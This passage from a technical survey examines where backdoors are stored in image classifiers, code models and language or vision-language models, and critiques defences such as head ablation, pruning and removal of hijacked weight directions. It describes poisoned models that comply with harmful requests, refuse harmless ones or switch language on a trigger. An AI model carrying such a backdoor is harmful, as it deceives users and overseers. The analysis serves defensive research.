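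None of these results place the backdoor in a single layer. The edit removed the same direction from every block at once, so it shows that the backdoor depends on a signal but not which block produces it. Editing one block at a time would narrow this down, but might still not identify the best place for a repair. In language models, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the layers where restoring activations brought back a fact were unrelated to the layers where editing the weights worked best to change it.

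### Recognising the trigger and scoring the target class

These interventions help explain why the last-layer signature is strong for some backdoors and weak for others. Zhuang and colleagues found that the last layer of ResNet-18 was critical for backdoors triggered by fixed shapes but not for one triggered by a filter. Fields and colleagues, who looked only at last-layer weights, missed many more backdoors with filter triggers than with polygon triggers. Both findings are consistent with hidden layers turning a filtered image into something the ordinary last layer already classifies as the target class, although the two teams trained their networks differently.

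Training on poisoned data can also visibly change parameters that the backdoor doesn't need. Bilgin found that it moved the last layer's biases abnormally far in federated learning, but Zhuang and colleagues never found a bias to be critical to the backdoor in the image classifiers they analysed. The biases may shift because the poisoned data has a higher share of target labels, without contributing much to the backdoor.

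In vision transformers, the patches can carry a visible trigger from the start, while the class token receives it only near the end. The network therefore recognises the trigger in earlier layers than those where it raises the target class's score. These two steps may be closer together for subtler triggers. Karayalçin and colleagues tested this indirectly by comparing each class's row of last-layer weights with the output matrices of the early blocks. If an early block already writes strongly along one class's row, that class may be the target. The test needs no images, and it worked well for WaNet and for BPP, an attack that slightly reduces the number of colours. Its results were borderline for SSBA, whose trigger differs for each image, and it failed for patch triggers.

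## Backdoors inside language and vision-language models

A language model makes one classification per token. At each position in a text, the last layer turns a hidden state $h$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them. Training compares the resulting probabilities with the token that actually comes next. An attacker may want the model to produce a single wrong word or to adopt a behaviour, such as answering in French or complying with harmful requests. The argument about last-layer weights is weaker for language models because they classify at every position over a large vocabulary, and because the attacker's target may be a behaviour rather than one token.

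### What survives of the last-layer argument

Each vocabulary token has its own row of last-layer weights. As in the GradSentry calculation, the layer's gradient is a sum with one term for each token the model has to predict. As in image classifiers, the output error is prediction minus label, and each row affects only its own token's score. The comparison between labellings also holds at the first token where the attacker's answer differs from the correct one.

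At that token, a trigger prompt $i$ and a near-trigger prompt $j$ contribute

$$(d_i \cdot d_j)\,(h_i \cdot h_j)$$

to the last layer's share of $G_T \cdot G_A$. In a ReLU image classifier with one target class, neither factor can be negative. In a language model both can. Language models, like vision transformers, normalise the final hidden state, so its entries can have either sign. The first factor is −1 if, for example, the attacker's first token for one prompt is the correct first token for the other, and the remaining two tokens differ. Suppose the correct answer to one harmful request starts with "I" ("I cannot help") and the attacker's answer to another also starts with "I" ("I would begin by"). The two prompts then push the row for "I" in opposite directions.

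If all the attacker's answers start with the same token and the hidden states have positive inner products, the clean–trojaned gap is still the larger one for the last layer as a whole, but this no longer holds for each individual weight, and a single outlying row is no longer expected. A backdoor that switches the output to French slightly raises the scores of thousands of tokens, and ordinary French text raises the scores of the same tokens.

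In the hidden layers, each block adds its output to the hidden state it receives. If $e_l$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the hidden state after block $l$, and $B_l$ is the Jacobian of what the block adds, then

$$e_{l-1} = e_l + B_l^{\top} e_l.$$

Because the first term is an unchanged copy of the error at the output, part of that error reaches every block directly. A large gradient in one block is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor depends on that block.

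These copies move between layers but stay at the same token position. Each block has attention heads, which move information from one token to another, and a small feed-forward network, usually called the MLP, which processes each token separately. If the trigger comes before the token that starts the answer, at least one head has to carry its effect forward. This is a good reason to look for backdoors in attention heads, as most of the studies below do.

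### The test on models of source code

Hussain, Rabin and Alipour's *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* looked for the last-layer signature that Fields and colleagues found in image classifiers. The models it tested sort code into two classes, either "safe" and "vulnerable" or "clone" and "not a clone", rather than writing text, which makes this a fairly direct test of the original argument.

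The team examined 27 backdoored versions of nine pre-trained models, with 2% to 5% of the training data poisoned. The trigger was either a line of code that does nothing or a renamed variable. Attack success rates were 93% to 99% for renamed variables, 97% to 100% for dead code in clone detection, and 43% to 87% for dead code in defect detection. For each model, the team plotted the distribution of last-layer weights for the two classes. The target class's curve was not shifted to the right in any model.

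They then froze the pre-trained weights of four models and trained only the classifier. With renamed variables, attack success was still 61% to 74%, and again the target's weights showed no major shift. (Dead code worked only 10% to 25% of the time in this setting, so those networks say little.)

Hussain and colleagues suggest that larger models spread the backdoor over more weights, and that triggers in code are subtler and need smaller changes. The frozen networks are evidence against the first explanation, because training could change only the classifier. A simpler explanation is that the features have mixed signs, so adding them to a row of the classifier's weights may leave the row's average almost unchanged, as in vision transformers.

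The test is also less sensitive than the original. With two classes, the second-largest average is also the smallest, so the statistic $Q$ always equals 1 and cannot flag anything. The team had to judge the curves by eye, which could miss a small shift.

### Triggers that switch the language

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors that developers planted for research while pre-training models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. One sequence of three Latin words makes these models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

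To find the heads involved, the researchers used activation patching, which copies part of a network's activity from one run into another. They wrote ten fake Latin triggers per language, matched to the real one in length. They ran the model on an English passage followed by a fake trigger, replaced the output of one head with its average output after the real trigger, and measured

$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger, head replaced}) - \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger}),$$

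where $y$ is the first token of the passage's continuation in French or German. A large $\Delta$ means that the head carries information that distinguishes the real trigger from the fake one.

They repeated the procedure without any triggers, copying head outputs from passages in French, German, Italian or Spanish into runs on English passages. This identified the heads that normally keep a text in its language. They then compared the top ten heads from each search using the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. For the same language, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. Two random sets would give an index below 0.01.

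The models contain no triggers for Italian or Spanish, yet those languages used largely the same heads as French and German. The trigger therefore probably reuses heads that the models normally use to handle language. However, both searches measured the probability of a French or German token, so they were bound to favour heads that help produce the new language. The overlap is weaker evidence of how the model recognises the Latin words.

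Patching whole layers showed that the signal distinguishing the real trigger from a fake one formed within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers, usually at the trigger's last token. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the heads that mattered most were mainly in the last third of the network. Image transformers with patch triggers have a similar gap between the layers that carry the trigger and the later layers where it affects the output.

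Disabling the shared heads worsened the models' predictions of German continuations more than disabling random heads did, both with the trigger and in ordinary German text. It had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models several ways to produce French. A defender who removed these heads would therefore have damaged the models' German and left the French backdoor largely intact.

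### Removing heads from fine-tuned models

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) planted three backdoors in each of two language models by fine-tuning. They patched each attention head's output from triggered prompts into clean ones and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the attacker's answer. Then they set the outputs of the top heads to zero on triggered prompts. The table shows the attack success rate.

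| Model | Backdoor | No heads removed | 8 removed | 32 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Labels world news as sport | 100% | 95.16% | 9.68% |
| Llama-2-7B | Refuses harmless requests | 100% | 99.22% | 69.53% |
| Llama-2-7B | Complies with harmful requests | 75.78% | 11.72% | 3.52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Labels world news as sport | 91.94% | 85.48% | 30.65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refuses harmless requests | 100% | 87.50% | 90.62% |
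| Qwen2.5-7B | Complies with harmful requests | 78.91% | 77.34% | 54.30% |

According to the abstract, removing about 3% of the heads cuts attack success by more than 90%. But this is true in only two of the six cases.

Removing a direction often worked better than removing attention heads. The researchers added up the average outputs of the same 32 heads on triggered prompts and subtracted the total from the hidden state at one layer. At the best layer, this reduced the success rate of Llama's refusal backdoor to 4.69%. Other parts of the model may write along the same direction, and the subtraction would cancel their contributions too. The harmful-request backdoor in Qwen still succeeded 55.86% of the time after the subtraction.

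Some of these drops may be overstated. The LessWrong post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* reproduced the experiments and argues that the usual metric counts only one exact output, so a model that refuses in slightly different words is counted as free of the backdoor.

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) found much stronger effects from single heads. They forced one head at a time to attend equally to all preceding tokens, so that it still produced output but no longer favored some tokens over others. In the most sensitive layers of a backdoored Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered attack success by between 38.2% and 60.2%, depending on the trigger and the head.

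Yu and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-7B and almost the same trigger, a phrase giving the current year as 2024, yet a single head in one study mattered more than 32 heads did in the other. One backdoor put "Aha" before the answer, while the other produced a refusal. The interventions also differed. A head that attends equally to everything still writes to the hidden state, which may disrupt later layers more than silencing the head would. In the "Aha" model, every head in the critical layer had nearly the same effect, between 39.8% and 43.2%, so it seems more likely that the layer is sensitive to disturbance than that a few heads are dedicated to the backdoor.

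As the first stage of a defence, Lin and colleagues also planted their own backdoors in models that already had one. This moved the original trigger's critical layer in Qwen from layer 18 to layer 4. The next table gives results for another model, which an attacker had poisoned during reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each figure is the average drop in attack success from disabling one head in the given layer.

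| New backdoors | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding them | 28.4% | 97.0% | 22.3% | 18.9% | 97.0% |
| After adding them | 92.8% | 22.1% | 84.7% | 96.0% | 19.5% |

The original mechanism may not have moved. The new backdoors had a fixed answer, and after the extra training the old trigger tended to produce that answer too, so the second row of figures probably describes a different behaviour set off by the same words. Either way, the critical layers found in one version of a model may be out of date after further fine-tuning.

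### Pruning without the trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot rank heads in this way. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether general pruning would remove a backdoor before it damaged the rest of the model. They expected a backdoor to occupy a small circuit and general ability to be spread widely. They removed attention heads, MLP layers or individual weights at several levels, and measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 0.25.

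The expectation held best for backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Removing half the attention heads reduced average attack success from about 21% to 10%, and removing half the MLP layers reduced it to 7%. MMLU scores fell to between 0.43 and 0.45, about three quarters of the original. For backdoors that make the model's tone strongly negative, the same kinds of pruning reduced attack success from 46% to about 26%, while MMLU fell from 0.58 to about 0.44. Hughes and colleagues conclude that this second type of backdoor is spread across the model at least as widely as general ability.

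The contrast is smaller after correcting for guessing. A model that scores 0.44 on MMLU keeps about 58% of its original margin over chance. The sentiment backdoor kept 57% of its success, and the refusal backdoor kept 48% after head pruning and 33% after MLP pruning. Only MLP pruning, then, clearly weakened the refusal backdoor more than general ability. Part of that drop may come from general damage, since writing a harmful answer also takes some skill.

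At 90% sparsity, the success rate of the sentiment backdoor rose to between 61% and 81%, although MMLU accuracy had fallen to chance. The backdoor is unlikely to have worked better in such a badly damaged model. Another language model judged whether each answer was strongly negative, and it may have misjudged incoherent text. Scoring the same pruned models on prompts without the trigger would show whether it did.

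Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, used gradients to choose which heads to remove from BERT, a small model that they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews. The score of head $h$ in layer $l$ is the length of the gradient of its key weights, which help to determine where the head attends, added up over batches of clean data:

$$I_h^{l} = \sum_{\text{batches}} \left\lVert \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W^{l}_{h,\text{key}}} \right\rVert_2 .$$

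They removed the lowest-scoring heads until accuracy on clean data fell to the 85% limit, then fine-tuned the pruned model on clean data. The table shows the share of negative reviews containing the trigger that the model classified as positive. The trigger was either an unusual sentence structure or a rewriting in the style of poetry or the Bible.

| Repair | Sentence structure | Style |
|---|---|---|
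| Fine-tuning only | 41.73% | 35.37% |
| Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate | 33.35% | 28.22% |
| Gradient-based head pruning | 31.71% | 30.29% |

Most of the improvement was available without any pruning, simply by raising the learning rate.

The score has three weaknesses. A head's attention depends on the product of its query and key weights, so doubling the key weights and halving the query weights halves the score without changing the output. The score also ignores the weights that determine what information the head passes on. Finally, it works only if backdoor heads have small gradients on clean data, but Zhou and colleagues found larger gradients in the backdoor neurons of speech networks. If heads behave like those neurons, the method would keep the heads it should remove.

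Besides attention heads, each block contains an MLP, which has three weight matrices in most current language models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) prunes neurons in the MLP, and its defence worked best in almost every model when it changed all three matrices together. Testing the matrices separately could easily miss a backdoor that spans several of them in one block.

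### Removing directions from a weight update

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, looked for the backdoor in the weight changes from fine-tuning. The models they studied describe images or answer questions about them. An image encoder feeds a small adapter, which translates image features into a language model's input space. In the main tests, the attacker trains only the adapter, so that the model writes a fixed phrase when an image contains the trigger.

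Fine-tuning updates a weight matrix, and a singular value decomposition of that update finds the input directions along which it acts most strongly. Yang and colleagues compared the main directions of the backdoored update with those of a benign one. Most were within 30 degrees of a benign direction. In each of six attacks, however, one was more than 70 degrees away, even though the two updates were about equally strong overall. The team calls such directions hijacked, because the backdoor seems to take over a direction the task would otherwise use.

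If the columns of $D$ are the hijacked directions, the repair is

$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{backdoored}} - \Delta W\, D D^{\top}.$$

For inputs along those directions, the layer goes back to its pre-trained behaviour, while the rest of the update stays.

A defender has no benign update to compare with, but can approximate one by training the original weights for eight steps on 64 clean examples. This works because an update is a sum of gradient steps, and its main directions change little after the first few steps. Within two steps, the directions the method identified had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those found using a fully trained benign model.

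Across two models, two tasks and six attacks, the repair reduced attack success from at least 81% to zero in all 24 cases. Performance on clean images usually changed little, though in one case the question-answering score fell from 70.2 to 61.4. Several attacks still worked well when three directions were compared, but none did with ten.

The hijacked directions were necessary for the backdoor, but they were not sufficient, since keeping only them and discarding the rest of the update gave a low attack success rate. The method also worked when the attacker had trained all 7 billion parameters, and on an image transformer, where it reduced attack success from 95.29% to zero. However, it edits every fine-tuned matrix at once, so it does not identify which layer stores the backdoor.

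### Why the results disagree

Labelling is one likely cause. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared attacks that relabel the poisoned examples with clean-label attacks, which add the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For each backdoor, they took the 60 features that contributed most to the change in the target's margin and sorted these features by when they were active, using clean and poisoned models on inputs with and without the trigger. The counts below are for a news classifier built on Gemma-2-9B and are listed in order for a rare-token trigger, a phrase trigger and a sentence-style trigger.

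| Feature | Relabelled examples | Clean-label examples |
|---|---|---|
| Active mainly with both trigger and poisoned weights | 35, 27, 29 | 10, 12, 16 |
| Normally active, but switched off by the backdoor | 14, 19, 9 | 6, 14, 13 |
| Mixed: shared with ordinary processing | 10, 9, 13 | 26, 25, 23 |
| Changed by the poisoned weights even without the trigger | 1, 5, 9 | 18, 9, 8 |

Labelling mattered more than the kind of trigger. In a clean-label attack, the model can often predict the correct label from the text alone, so the output errors are small and training can tie the trigger to features the model already uses for that class. When the label is false, the text's features predict a different label from the one given in training, so the model has to learn a response specific to the trigger.

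Existing defences also differ in how well they work against relabelled and clean-label examples. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, two defences reduced attack success to about 16% and 17% for relabelled examples but left it around 90% for clean-label ones. A third left it at 92% for relabelled examples but reduced it to 31% for clean-label ones. The exact counts in the table depend on the cut-offs that Zeng and colleagues chose, but the defence results do not.

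The behaviour a backdoor triggers probably also affects how easy the backdoor is to isolate. A model trained on several languages already has heads for choosing between them, so a language trigger only has to activate those heads. A model would rarely produce the fixed phrase used in the vision-language attacks when describing an ordinary image, which may be why the phrase's direction stands out so clearly. Tone affects word choice throughout an answer, and many parts of a model can influence it. Behaviour cannot be the whole explanation, because in the experiments of Yu and colleagues, removing 32 heads almost eliminated the harmful-request backdoor in Llama but left most of it in Qwen, even though the data and training recipe were the same.

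Different experiments may also be detecting different steps of one process. *Analyzing and Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* traced a backdoor for toxic language mainly to MLPs in early layers and to the embedding, which turns each token into a vector. This is consistent with the model recognising a trigger word at that word's position, before attention carries the signal to the answer. A trigger made of sentence structure or style has no single position, so the model must combine several tokens to detect it. An ablation will identify whichever step the rest of the network cannot replace.

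The way the attacker trains the model limits where a backdoor can be stored. If only the adapter is trainable, all the changed weights must be in the adapter. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which restricts the change in each weight matrix to a few directions, in their case at most 16. Both set-ups favour a compact backdoor. The language triggers, by contrast, formed during pre-training, when every weight could change and the model was still learning French and German. Such a backdoor has no clean starting model, so a defender cannot compute the $\Delta W$ needed to remove hijacked directions.
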